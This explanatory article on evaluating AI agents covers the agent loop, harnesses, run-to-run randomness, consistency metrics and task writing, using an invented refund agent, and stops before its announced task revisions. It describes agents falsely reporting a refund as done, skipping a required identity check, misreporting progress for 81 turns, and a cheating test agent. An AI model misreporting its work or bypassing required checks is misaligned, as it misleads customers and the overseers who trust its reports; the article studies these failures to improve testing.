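# Evaluating AI agents whose tool use and answers vary from run to run

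## What an AI agent does and how a test of one is built

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that works in a loop. After receiving a request, it calls tools such as a database search or a payment function and reads the results, repeating this until it writes a reply. Companies use agents to write software, do research and serve customers. Evaluating an agent means giving it requests under controlled conditions and judging how well it handles them.

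Testing a chatbot that only answers questions is fairly simple in outline. The tester gives it a prompt, and a person or a program grades the answer. An agent also changes things. It edits files, cancels bookings and moves money, and it may do so differently the next time it gets the same request. Evaluators therefore have to check what it did as well as what it wrote, and run the same request more than once.

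### The loop

A language model on its own only produces text, so it can't open a database or send a payment. It can, however, write a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and fills in its parameters. According to *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the model only writes the request, while ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input. Engineers call the software around the model the *agent harness*. It runs this loop, passes on the tool calls and manages the model's input.

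The model receives a *tool description* for each available tool, with a name, explanatory text and a list of parameters. It does not receive the tool's code. If a refund tool takes amounts in cents but its description omits this, the model can only guess the unit or infer it from an error message. Some tools come with the harness, and others come from outside servers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents.

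One pass through the loop goes like this. The harness assembles a prompt out of standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call or with plain text. If there is a tool call, the harness runs it, adds both the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole thing back. The model then chooses again, with one more result in front of it. When it produces text without any tool call, the loop ends and the user gets that text as the final reply. (There are less graceful exits. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes caps on the number of tool-using rounds and on spending, either of which can cut a job off halfway.)

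OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, points out that the main output of such an agent is often the code it changes on the user's machine. The closing message marks the point where the loop stops, but nothing in the basic loop checks whether the message is true.

### An invented refund agent

As an invented example, a refund agent for an online shop has four tools. `find_order` looks up an order by its number, or by the customer's email address and zip code together. `get_policy` returns the shop's rules on a topic. `issue_refund` takes an order number and an amount and sends the money back to the customer's card. `send_message` shows the customer a message and returns their reply. To keep the example short, this agent asks questions inside the loop, though many real agents would end the loop and wait for the customer to write again.

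In an invented example, a customer writes that the kettle in order 4417 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The agent proceeds as follows.

1. It calls `find_order` with the number 4417. The result shows one kettle, price $40, delivery six days ago, zip code 60614, no refund so far.
2. It calls `get_policy` with the topic "damaged goods". The result states that the shop refunds damaged goods in full within 30 days of delivery, and that the customer must give the zip code on the order before any refund.
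3. It calls `send_message` to ask for the zip code. The answer comes back: 60614.
4. It calls `issue_refund` with order 4417 and $40. The result reads "refund created" and gives a reference number.
5. It makes no further call and ends with the reply "I've refunded $40 to your card."

Each choice depended on the result before it. If the delivery had been two months ago, the right fourth step would have been a refusal, and if the customer had given the wrong zip code, the agent should have stopped there. The model put the sequence together from the request, the four descriptions and whatever the tools returned, without a programmer writing out the steps. That freedom is why people want an agent for the job, but it also makes the agent awkward to test.

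### The parts of a test

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building such tests, sets out a vocabulary that fits the refund agent with little change. ("Eval" is the trade's short word for an evaluation.)

A *task* is one test case, with a fixed request, a starting state and a rule for success. For the invented refund agent, the request is the message about the cracked kettle. The starting state is a copy of the shop's database in which order 4417 has no refund, together with a scripted customer who answers "60614" when the agent asks for the zip code. The rule for success might be that the database ends up with exactly one refund on order 4417, for $40, and that the customer gave the correct zip code before the agent issued the refund.

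A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one task. Anthropic calls it a "trial". The team restores the database between runs, because a refund left over from one run would change the problem in the next. The *transcript* is the full record of a run's messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Other writers call it a trace or a trajectory. The five numbered steps above are a shortened transcript with the reasoning left out.

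The *outcome* is the state of the environment when the run ends. For the refund agent, that means the records in the shop's test database, in particular whether they include a $40 refund. If the agent writes "I've refunded $40 to your card," that sentence is part of the transcript, and it is false if the database contains no such refund.

A *grader* is whatever scores the run, which can be code, a second language model, or a person. One task can have several graders. For example, code can check the database for the refund while a person reads the messages and decides whether they were courteous.

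The word "harness" causes some confusion because testers also speak of an evaluation harness, the separate software that sets up the tasks, starts the runs and collects the scores. The agent harness is part of what they are testing.

Anthropic states that a test of an agent tests the model and the harness together, which affects how to read a score. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, list what a harness controls: how it presents the tools to the model, what stays in the model's context as the work gets longer, how it reports errors to the model, and when the agent retries or stops. Any of these can determine whether a run succeeds.

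Suppose the payment system in the invented shop is slow, and `issue_refund` times out after ten seconds without paying. One harness returns the line "timed out, no refund created", and the model tries again. Another returns an empty result, and the model treats that as success and tells the customer the refund went through, though no money was paid. The model, its four tools and the request are the same in both cases. If the shop's team blamed the model for the second outcome and replaced it with a better one, the fault in the harness might well remain.

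*Benchmarks*, the public collections of tasks on which developers compare models, have the same problem. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) objects that a published score usually names only the model, although the harness helped to produce it. A team with a product should test the agent its customers will use, with the same harness and tool descriptions, and should treat a change to any of these as a new agent that needs testing again.

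### Three runs with the same last sentence

The final reply is the part of a run that customers see and the easiest part to read, but it is weak evidence of what happened in the run. For example, three more invented runs of the kettle task all end with the sentence "I've refunded $40 to your card."

In one of them the agent looks up the order, reads the policy, asks for the zip code and calls `issue_refund` as before, but the tool returns "request received" because the shop's payment system has put the refund on hold until someone supplies a reason code. The model treats this as a completed refund and tells the customer it is done. When the run ends, the database shows no refund, and none will follow because nobody knows it is missing. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this *false success*, meaning that the agent reports that an action is complete when the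 state of the system shows it is not. A crash or an apology would have alerted someone, but in this run the customer leaves satisfied and only discovers the problem from a bank statement.

In another run, the agent begins with the policy, then asks the customer for an email address and zip code and looks up the order by those details instead of by its number. It finds order 4417 and refunds $40. This route is as good as the one the task's writer probably pictured, in which the agent looks up the order first and asks for the zip code later as a separate step. The customer gave the right zip code before any money moved, and the lookup would have failed with a wrong one. According to Anthropic, agents regularly find valid approaches that test designers did not foresee, so its guide advises against insisting on a fixed sequence of tool calls.

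In the remaining run, the agent looks up the order, reads the policy and issues the refund without asking for the zip code. The database ends up correct, with one refund of $40 on the right order, and nobody lost anything because the person asking really was the customer. But an agent that behaves like this will also issue a refund to anyone else who has obtained an order number. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call a correct end state a *corrupt success* when the agent reached it by breaking the required procedure.

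Here is how four simple ways of scoring would treat these invented runs.

| What the grader looks at | No refund made | Unusual lookup | No identity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final reply | pass | pass | pass |
| The refund in the database | fail | pass | pass |
| The four expected tool calls, in the expected order | pass | fail | fail |
| The refund in the database, and the correct zip code before it | fail | pass | fail |

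Only the last row gets all three right. Perhaps surprisingly, the third row fails the agent that did good work by another route and passes the agent that paid nothing, because that agent made every expected call in the expected order. A list of calls records only what the agent attempted, so checking whether the attempt worked requires looking in the database.

This is why tests of customer service agents commonly start from the outcome. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench*, an early and influential benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and a program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should have reached. They did the work at the software company Sierra, which still follows this principle. In the banking tasks of *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra's current successor to *τ-bench*, an agent succeeds if it makes the right changes to a simulated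 database, regardless of how convincing it sounds.

Still, comparing databases alone would not catch the run that skipped the identity check. Yao and colleagues described a passing result as perhaps necessary but not sufficient, because an agent can break the shop's policy by issuing a return without the user's confirmation and still leave the same records as one that asked.

The advice not to prescribe an agent's route conflicts somewhat with the demand that it follow procedure. The conflict mostly disappears when the task separates the steps the shop requires from those the task's author merely expected. The agent must get the zip code before issuing the refund because a rule requires it, but it can look up the order before or after checking the policy because that sequence doesn't matter. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent makes a similar distinction. It requires an identity check,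 a capped refund and a confirmation among the tool calls, and it also checks for the processed refund in the final state.

### Where the difficulty lies

The kettle task is about as small as an agent task can be, but it has all three difficulties that make agents hard to evaluate.

Ordinary software returns the same output for the same input, so one test of a function usually settles whether it handles that input. An agent may respond differently each time. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* gives the example of a user who asks whether to bring an umbrella. The agent might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. All the invented runs above could come from the same agent. If the team saw only the run with the unusual lookup, they would conclude that the agent was ready for customers, while a colleague who saw only the run without an identity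 check would want to keep it away from the payment system.

There can also be several correct ways to complete a task, so the scoring rule has to accept good solutions that nobody has thought of yet and still reject bad ones that resemble them. Writing such a rule takes a little care with one order and four tools, and much more when the agent has dozens of tools or when the test has to judge a written explanation that can't be checked against a database record.

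Finally, a failed run does not by itself show what caused the failure. The model may have made a mistake, as when it issued the refund despite having been given the zip code rule. But in the run that paid nothing, much of the blame belongs to a tool that returns "request received" when a refund is on hold. The request may also be ambiguous. If order 4417 had contained two kettles and the customer had asked for "my money back", refunding either $40 or $80 would be reasonable, and the agent could fail by choosing the amount the task's author did not intend. Sometimes the test itself is wrong. Sierra's latest release corrects earlier tasks that were ambiguous or listed the wrong expected actions, so some agents had presumably lost marks for good work. Looking for a better model would not fix a problem with the tool, the request or the test.

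## Why the same request produces different runs

In the invented examples so far, one refund agent handled the same request about a cracked kettle in four different ways. Real agents also vary, even when nobody has changed the model, the tools or the request. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software that runs a language model normally picks each word partly at random. Some comes from rounding in the servers' arithmetic, and some from tools and customers that respond differently from run to run.

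### Random choice and temperature

A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A program called the decoder converts these scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, and adds it to the text. Tool calls are also text, so the agent's choice of tool depends on the same random draws.

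*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much of a lottery it is. The decoder divides every score by the temperature T before turning the scores into probabilities:

`probability of token i = exp(score_i / T) / Σ_j exp(score_j / T)`

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates the formula with a toy support agent that has four possible next moves. The model gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case, 1.0 to asking a question and −1.0 to denying the request. Only the temperature changes between the rows below.

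| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask a question | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, this agent would do something other than look up the order in more than a third of its runs. As the temperature falls toward 0, nearly all the probability moves to the top option. At exactly 0, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called *greedy decoding*.

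A different token often changes only the wording of a chat reply, but it can make an agent escalate instead of doing a lookup. The result of that escalation then goes into the next prompt, so the agent makes every later choice with different context.

The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, or *seed*. In principle, a tester could repeat a run exactly, even at temperature 1, by fixing the seed, model, input and arithmetic, but the arithmetic is hard to control.

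### Why temperature 0 doesn't settle it

Setting the temperature to 0 usually doesn't make runs identical, though many testers expect it to. Part of the reason is that computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding the 0.1 gives 0.1.

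A language model adds up a great many numbers for every token. If the order of addition changes between runs, the scores change slightly, which is enough to swap two nearly tied tokens. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows an example. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another answer to the same question, the probabilities at the same position were 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have", so greedy decoding chose "have".

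Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to parallel threads on the graphics processor, whose scheduling varies. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this common explanation. Its engineers repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a processor and got exactly the same result each time. They traced the variation instead to *batching*, in which a server handles several users' requests together. The server's low-level routines add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests are in the batch. That number depends on how busy the server is, so other people's traffic can change a customer's answer even though no information passes between users.

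The same engineers asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the engineers switched to routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

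This kind of variation can therefore be removed, but doing so slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version of the fix. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that other serving software has begun to adopt such routines. But a team that rents a model through a commercial service can't install them, and Hydari and Iqbal add that using a fixed seed usually doesn't remove this source of variation there.

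The effect on scores can be large or small. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. In a common low-precision number format, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 9 percentage points. With higher-precision numbers, its accuracy did not vary. But the contest has only 30 questions, so each one moves the score by more than three points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point.

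*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web development agents, happened to include two runs of the same model on the same 980 tasks, both at temperature 0, and 113 of the tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. The total score can change much less than the individual results. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent solved 88 of 100 tasks in one execution and 91 in another. It lost six of its earlier successes and gained nine new ones, so 15 results changed.

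### Tools, customers and the clock

A greedy decoder with perfectly repeatable arithmetic would still produce different runs if its inputs changed. Hydari and Iqbal list several ways this happens. The harness may retrieve different documents or assemble the prompt differently. A timeout may trigger a retry in only one run. A database, web page or clock reading may have changed since the last attempt.

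Suppose a shop refunds damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, and a customer asks its refund agent about a damaged order that arrived 29 days ago. The agent should grant the refund today, but if the customer sends the same message two days later, it should refuse. The payment tool may also respond immediately in the morning and time out in the busy afternoon. Restoring the database between runs is therefore not enough to reproduce the same conditions, so test teams also set the clock and replay recorded tool results.

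Customer behavior is harder to hold constant. The kettle task's customer follows a script, but in *τ-bench* and many similar tests, a second language model plays the customer and makes its own random choices. For example, it might give the zip code immediately in one run, ask why the shop needs it in another, and give an old address in a third. The refund agent then faces three different conversations, and if it fails in the third, the simulated customer may be the cause. A fixed script removes this variation, but the test then leaves out a difficulty that the agent will certainly meet in the shop.

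An average score can stay fairly stable even with all of these sources of variation. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that call tools and work with images, repeated its whole evaluation three times with a new environment, simulated user and agent each time. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for Kimi 2.6. These figures don't show how many individual tasks switched between success and failure, and the REFLEX example suggests that could be many more than the small changes in the average imply.

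### Holding everything still except the model

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measures how much runs vary when each tool always returns the same output for the same input. It uses ten simulated tools for email, calendars, contacts and the like. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. One easy task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. A vague one was "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow."

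Yagubyan measured the similarity of tool-name sequences using *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer list and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, the invented refund agent normally looks up the order, reads the policy, messages the customer and issues the refund. In its unusual run, it read the policy, messaged the customer, looked up the order and issued the refund. Moving the lookup takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, so these two four-call runs score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

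Across all models and tasks, the average score was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for the arguments inside the calls, such as search phrases and dates. Yagubyan's argument score also drops when two runs call different tools at the same step, so the two scores overlap somewhat. The final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even where the tool sequences were identical. Since the tools could not vary, the differences came from the models and the way their providers ran them.

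The models did worse on vague requests, with an argument score of 0.52, compared with 0.72 on clearly specified tasks. This difference is bigger than the one Yagubyan found between most of the models.

Yagubyan also reports that 60% of first differences between runs appeared within the first two steps, and proposes that companies watch those steps for early signs of trouble. The figure is less striking because the tasks were short. Easy tasks took about two tool calls on average and hard ones about three, so there were few later steps where runs could diverge.

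Yagubyan split the combinations of model and task in half by how similar their tool sequences were across runs. The more consistent half got 90.2% of runs right, compared with 61.2% for the other half. Consistency in the arguments had no significant relation to success. Part of the link between tool sequences and success comes from the scoring rule, which failed any run that left out a required tool. Arguments can still matter. Two phrasings of a search may find the same email, but a refund agent that enters $40 in one run and $80 in the next has a problem, even if its tool sequences are identical.

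### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

The largest of these experiments, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems from open-source projects. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and automated tests check whether its fix works. Evaluators commonly run each task once and report the share solved.

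The researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2. They ran each model in two harnesses, a minimal one of their own called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym, both at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developers suggest. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on 500 tasks, which produced 60,000 transcripts with 1.88 million tool calls.

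Within a single configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. These are four of the 12.

| Model and harness | Temperature | Average solved | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 26.4% |
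| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8% | 25.2% |

Qwen3-32B scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another, with no change to the agent. A developer who had changed a line in the instructions between those runs would probably have announced a five-point improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that many published gains of two or three points could be noise, and they recommend several runs per task.

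The spread also depends on the number of tasks, because chance differences partly cancel over 500 tasks. On a suite of 50 similar tasks, closer to what a small team would write, the standard deviation would be roughly three times as large.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores steadier. For Qwen3-32B with nano-agent, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score with nano-agent by 11 points, as the table shows, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at either setting. A team that tests at temperature 0 for repeatability and then releases the agent at another temperature may therefore get test scores that differ noticeably from the released agent's performance.

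The researchers compared pairs of transcripts token by token to find where runs diverge. The first difference typically came within about the first 1% of the transcript. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, so greedy decoding delayed the divergence but didn't prevent it.

In one example, Qwen3-32B attempted the same coding task twice at temperature 0. The task was to change the Paginator class in Django, a Python web framework. Paginator divides long lists into pages, and the change would let programmers loop over a Paginator object directly to get its pages. The model's reasoning was identical in both runs for 93 tokens. At token 94, one run continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code."

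After "search", the model guessed the file's location and searched only that file. The guess was correct, but the model inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax, and the task failed. After "check", it searched the whole surrounding directory, read more of the code, found the right place for the method and passed.

Bjarnason and colleagues present this as a small difference that grew into opposite results. That's plausible, but two runs aren't enough to prove it. In the failing run, the agent found the right file and made its fatal mistake later. To show that the wording at token 94 mattered, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates.

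The study covers only open-weight models doing one kind of work, and it leaves out harnesses that summarise a long history to save space, as many commercial ones do. Its figures of 2.2 to 6.0 points therefore can't be used to estimate how much scores would vary for a refund agent on a different model. But the method is easy to apply to that agent, by running the whole suite several times without changing anything and comparing the scores.

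### How errors build up over a run

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. The usual calculation assumes that the agent gets each step right with the same probability *p*, that the steps are independent, and that a single wrong step ruins the task. The probability of success over *N* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *N* times:

`P(success) = p^N`

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete about 60% of ten-step tasks (0.95^10) and about 36% of twenty-step tasks. To complete 95% of twenty-step tasks, it would need to get 99.7% of steps right. By this arithmetic, an agent can do very well on individual steps and still fail most long tasks, but all three assumptions behind the calculation are doubtful.

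An agent can recover from some wrong steps. For example, one that calls a tool with a badly formatted date will often get an error message and try again. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake it doesn't repair ruins the task. If it caught and repaired half its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would be 97.5%, and its success rate over twenty steps would rise from 36% to 60%.

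The evidence suggests that agents often fail to repair their mistakes. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. In one simulated company, an agent sent a request for information to the wrong person and reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply.

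However, the sample included only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents notice their mistakes and go on to succeed. It does show that agents don't always correct a mistake when the evidence is in front of them.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Errors in one run often share a cause, which can make the formula underestimate the success rate per task. Suppose that 19 of every 20 requests to a shop's refund agent are routine, and the agent handles every step of them correctly. The twentieth involves an unfamiliar currency, and the agent gets every step wrong. Its average success rate is 95% per step and also 95% per task, however many steps the tasks have, because all the errors fall on the same few tasks.

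*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that positive correlation between errors at different steps makes long tasks exponentially worse. It infers this correlation from its finding that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. The finding may well be right, but the paper's formula gives failure probabilities above 1 for long enough tasks, so it can't hold as written. If the success rate at each step stays fixed, this kind of correlation makes a flawless run more likely. The faster decline more plausibly means that later steps are harder or that early mistakes disrupt them.

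The remaining assumption is that *p* stays the same throughout. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error. These findings are hard to separate because if an agent never recovers, its first mistake makes later steps wrong, and accuracy falls even if it makes no new mistakes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the multiplication requires the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did, which an average over all runs doesn't provide.

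Other data seemed to show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The research group METR measures how agents' success rates decline on tasks that take people longer. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the decline fits a constant risk of failure per minute of human work, but in 2026 he concluded that the risk falls during a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates like METR's can't show whether the risk falls, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones.

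If half of all tasks have a 99% success rate per step and the other half 80%, and these rates stay constant, 51% of runs are still free of error after ten steps and 41% after twenty. The losses slow down because most runs on the hard tasks fail within the first ten steps, leaving mainly runs on the easy ones. This can make it look as if the agent became more careful.

Repeated runs help to distinguish these cases. If every ten-step task had the same 51% chance of success, two runs of the same task would both succeed 26% of the time. In the mixed case, they both succeed 41% of the time, because both runs of an easy task tend to succeed. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data. In an earlier release, the results for five frontier models suggested that risk rises during a task. In the later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained its human times. Zhao adds that a rising risk and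 a loose match between human time and difficulty would look alike in this data, and that distinguishing them would require experiments on the same task at several lengths.

A team testing an agent can use `p^N` as a general warning about long tasks, but the formula is poor at predicting the success rate of a particular task. Running the whole task repeatedly and counting the successes avoids all three assumptions.

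### Putting a number on consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success rate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models answered 165 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning, and attempted 26 of the 50 airline tasks in *τ-bench*. The researchers excluded the other 24 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

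Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. Users can't set the temperature of reasoning models, so those ran on default settings. The study doesn't isolate the model as strictly as Yagubyan's does, because GAIA involves the changing web and *τ-bench* uses a simulated customer.

Their score for *outcome consistency* shows whether repeated runs of a task agree on success or failure. If *T* is the number of tasks and *p_t* is the share of successful runs on task *t*, then

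`C_out = (1/T) × Σ_t (2p_t − 1)²`

A task contributes 1 to the score if the agent succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five. Four successes contribute 0.36, and three contribute 0.04. A high score therefore means that the agent's results are predictable, whether they are successes or failures.

For the route, they compare every pair of runs of the same task in two ways. *Distributional consistency* looks only at how often each type of action occurs:

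`C_dist = 1 − average difference between the action frequencies of two runs`

The difference here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure that is 0 when two sets of frequencies are identical. *Sequence consistency* also takes the order into account, with the edit distance that Yagubyan used:

`C_seq = 1 − average (edit distance / length of the longer run)`

The normal and the unusual refund runs contain the same four calls, so they get 1 for distribution and only 0.5 for sequence. A last formula covers cost, time and the number of calls. It takes the standard deviation of each across runs, divides by its mean, averages these ratios and converts the result to a score between 0 and 1:

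`C_res = exp(−average (standard deviation / mean))`

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Distributional consistency was much higher than sequence consistency, meaning the agents chose similar kinds of action in each run but varied their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when". Yagubyan found fairly stable sequences, but with only two or three calls, which allow few possible orders. A GAIA question can require many more calls. Cost was also unpredictable, especially on GAIA. Over 24 months of new models, accuracy rose steadily on both *τ-bench* and GAIA, but overall reliability improved only moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA.

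Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. The formula could also explain the result, at least for outcomes, because a weak model that fails the same tasks every time gets a perfect consistency score on them.

Other studies give mixed results on this point. In Yagubyan's experiment, the small GPT-4.1-mini had the highest stability scores for both tool sequences and arguments, but Llama 3.3 70B had the least stable tool sequences, scoring well below the larger commercial models. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents decide three times, on the same data, whether financial returns were predictable. When the data had no real pattern, all three decisions agreed in 80% of cases for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra, but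 only 45% for the small Qwen3-32B. When the data had a weak pattern, agreement fell to 15% for Qwen3-32B and stayed at 70% or above for the others. A team therefore can't assume that a smaller model will behave more predictably on the team's tasks.

Newer and stronger models still vary from run to run. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 twice on each of 18 tasks in which an agent experiments on a chip's pins and then reconstructs the circuit. In the harder, black-box setting, the two scores for the same task differed by an average of 15.4 points for GPT-6 Astra and 16.0 for Opus 5.5. With guidance about the chip's function, the average differences fell to 11.0 and 7.1 points. The sample is small, but these differences are large for the strongest models of late 2026, and they suggest that variation depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the model.

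### Is variation a fault?

Some of this variation is harmless. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that variety in an agent's actions may simply reflect several equally valid choices. Rabanser and colleagues agree. They write that a brainstorming tool would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time, and that an agent may cope better with obstacles if it can change its route. They recommend that users weight the scores to suit the job and leave out consistency of route where it has no value.

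That is reasonable, but the team still has to decide which differences matter. A single score for similarity of route would mix harmless differences, such as the refund agent's unusual lookup, with serious ones, such as its skipped identity check. Outcomes should be consistent in this setting, since two customers with the same cracked kettle and the same evidence should both get a refund.

Rabanser and colleagues reject another objection, that reliability needs no separate study because more capable agents will become reliable anyway. They agree that an agent that succeeds every time is consistent, but reply that current agents fall far short of this on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. They also argue that two agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can need very different treatment.

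Suppose the invented shop tests two refund agents, and each succeeds in 90% of runs. The first fails whenever the customer paid with a gift card, which happens in a tenth of orders. The shop can send those orders to its staff and let the agent handle the rest. The second fails in one run out of ten on any order, so the shop can't pick out a group of orders to send to staff instead.

The argument about harder benchmarks is weaker for a shop than for a research field. Refunds for broken kettles don't get harder each year, and a better model may eventually handle them almost without error. The shop would still need repeated runs to find out whether that had happened, because an agent that fails one time in ten will usually pass a single test.

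## Writing test tasks that can be judged fairly

Repeated runs reduce the influence of chance on a score, but they can't correct a badly written task. If the rule for success is wrong, fifty runs will give the same wrong verdict, and the team will trust it more than a verdict from a single run.

### Collecting the first tasks

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds. Developers usually have some tasks already, in the checks they do by hand before each release. If the agent has users, the team can find more in the bug tracker and support queue, starting with the failures that hurt users most. For the invented refund agent, these might include a complaint that it refunded the wrong item and a case where it paid out long after the deadline.

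A suite this small gives noisy scores, as the experiments on coding agents showed, but Anthropic argues that changes made early in development tend to have large effects. Thirty tasks are enough to detect when an agent goes from solving a third of them to solving most of them, but not to detect a gain of three points. A mature agent needs a larger and harder suite. Waiting to build a suite makes the work harder, because the team then has to work out from a live system what the agent was supposed to do.

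A support ticket or bug report still needs rewriting before it can serve as a task. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) describes what happens otherwise in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents that takes its tasks from the history of software projects. The original problem descriptions were written for people who could ask each other questions, and the tests were written to check one particular fix. When a benchmark combines them, the description may leave out something needed to pass the tests.

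### The success rule and the reference solution

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts in the field, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. They should also be able to pass the task themselves. For a refund agent, the right experts are probably support staff who know the shop's rules. If they disagree, the task may be poorly worded, or the shop may never have decided what should happen in that situation.

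Experts can also disagree about whose interests the rule should serve. In a flight-booking task from *τ²-bench*, a successor to *τ-bench*, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written. Anthropic considers the model's solution better for the user, but the airline might object to it. The task's author has to decide whose interests the rule serves before anyone grades the run.

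The author should then write a *reference solution*, a worked answer that passes all the graders. It proves that the task is solvable and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. The graders might still reject other correct answers or accept bad ones. Reviewers for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, therefore also look at runs by leading agents and by an agent that tries to cheat, and experts in each field compare the instructions with what the grader tests.

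A grader can easily test for something the agent had no way of knowing. In an example from an audit of an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, a task asks for a script without giving a file path, but the tests look for the script at one particular path. An agent could write a correct script, save it somewhere sensible and still fail. Anthropic's rule is that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. When an agent has to look up a company's policy, the same principle can allow the grader to check requirements the agent can find with its tools.

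### Revising one refund task

In an invented example, the shop's team wants a task about a customer who received two lamps, one of them broken. In the first draft, the customer writes "A lamp I ordered came broken, please sort it out," and the run passes if the agent "handles the refund properly". The author improves the draft in six revisions.

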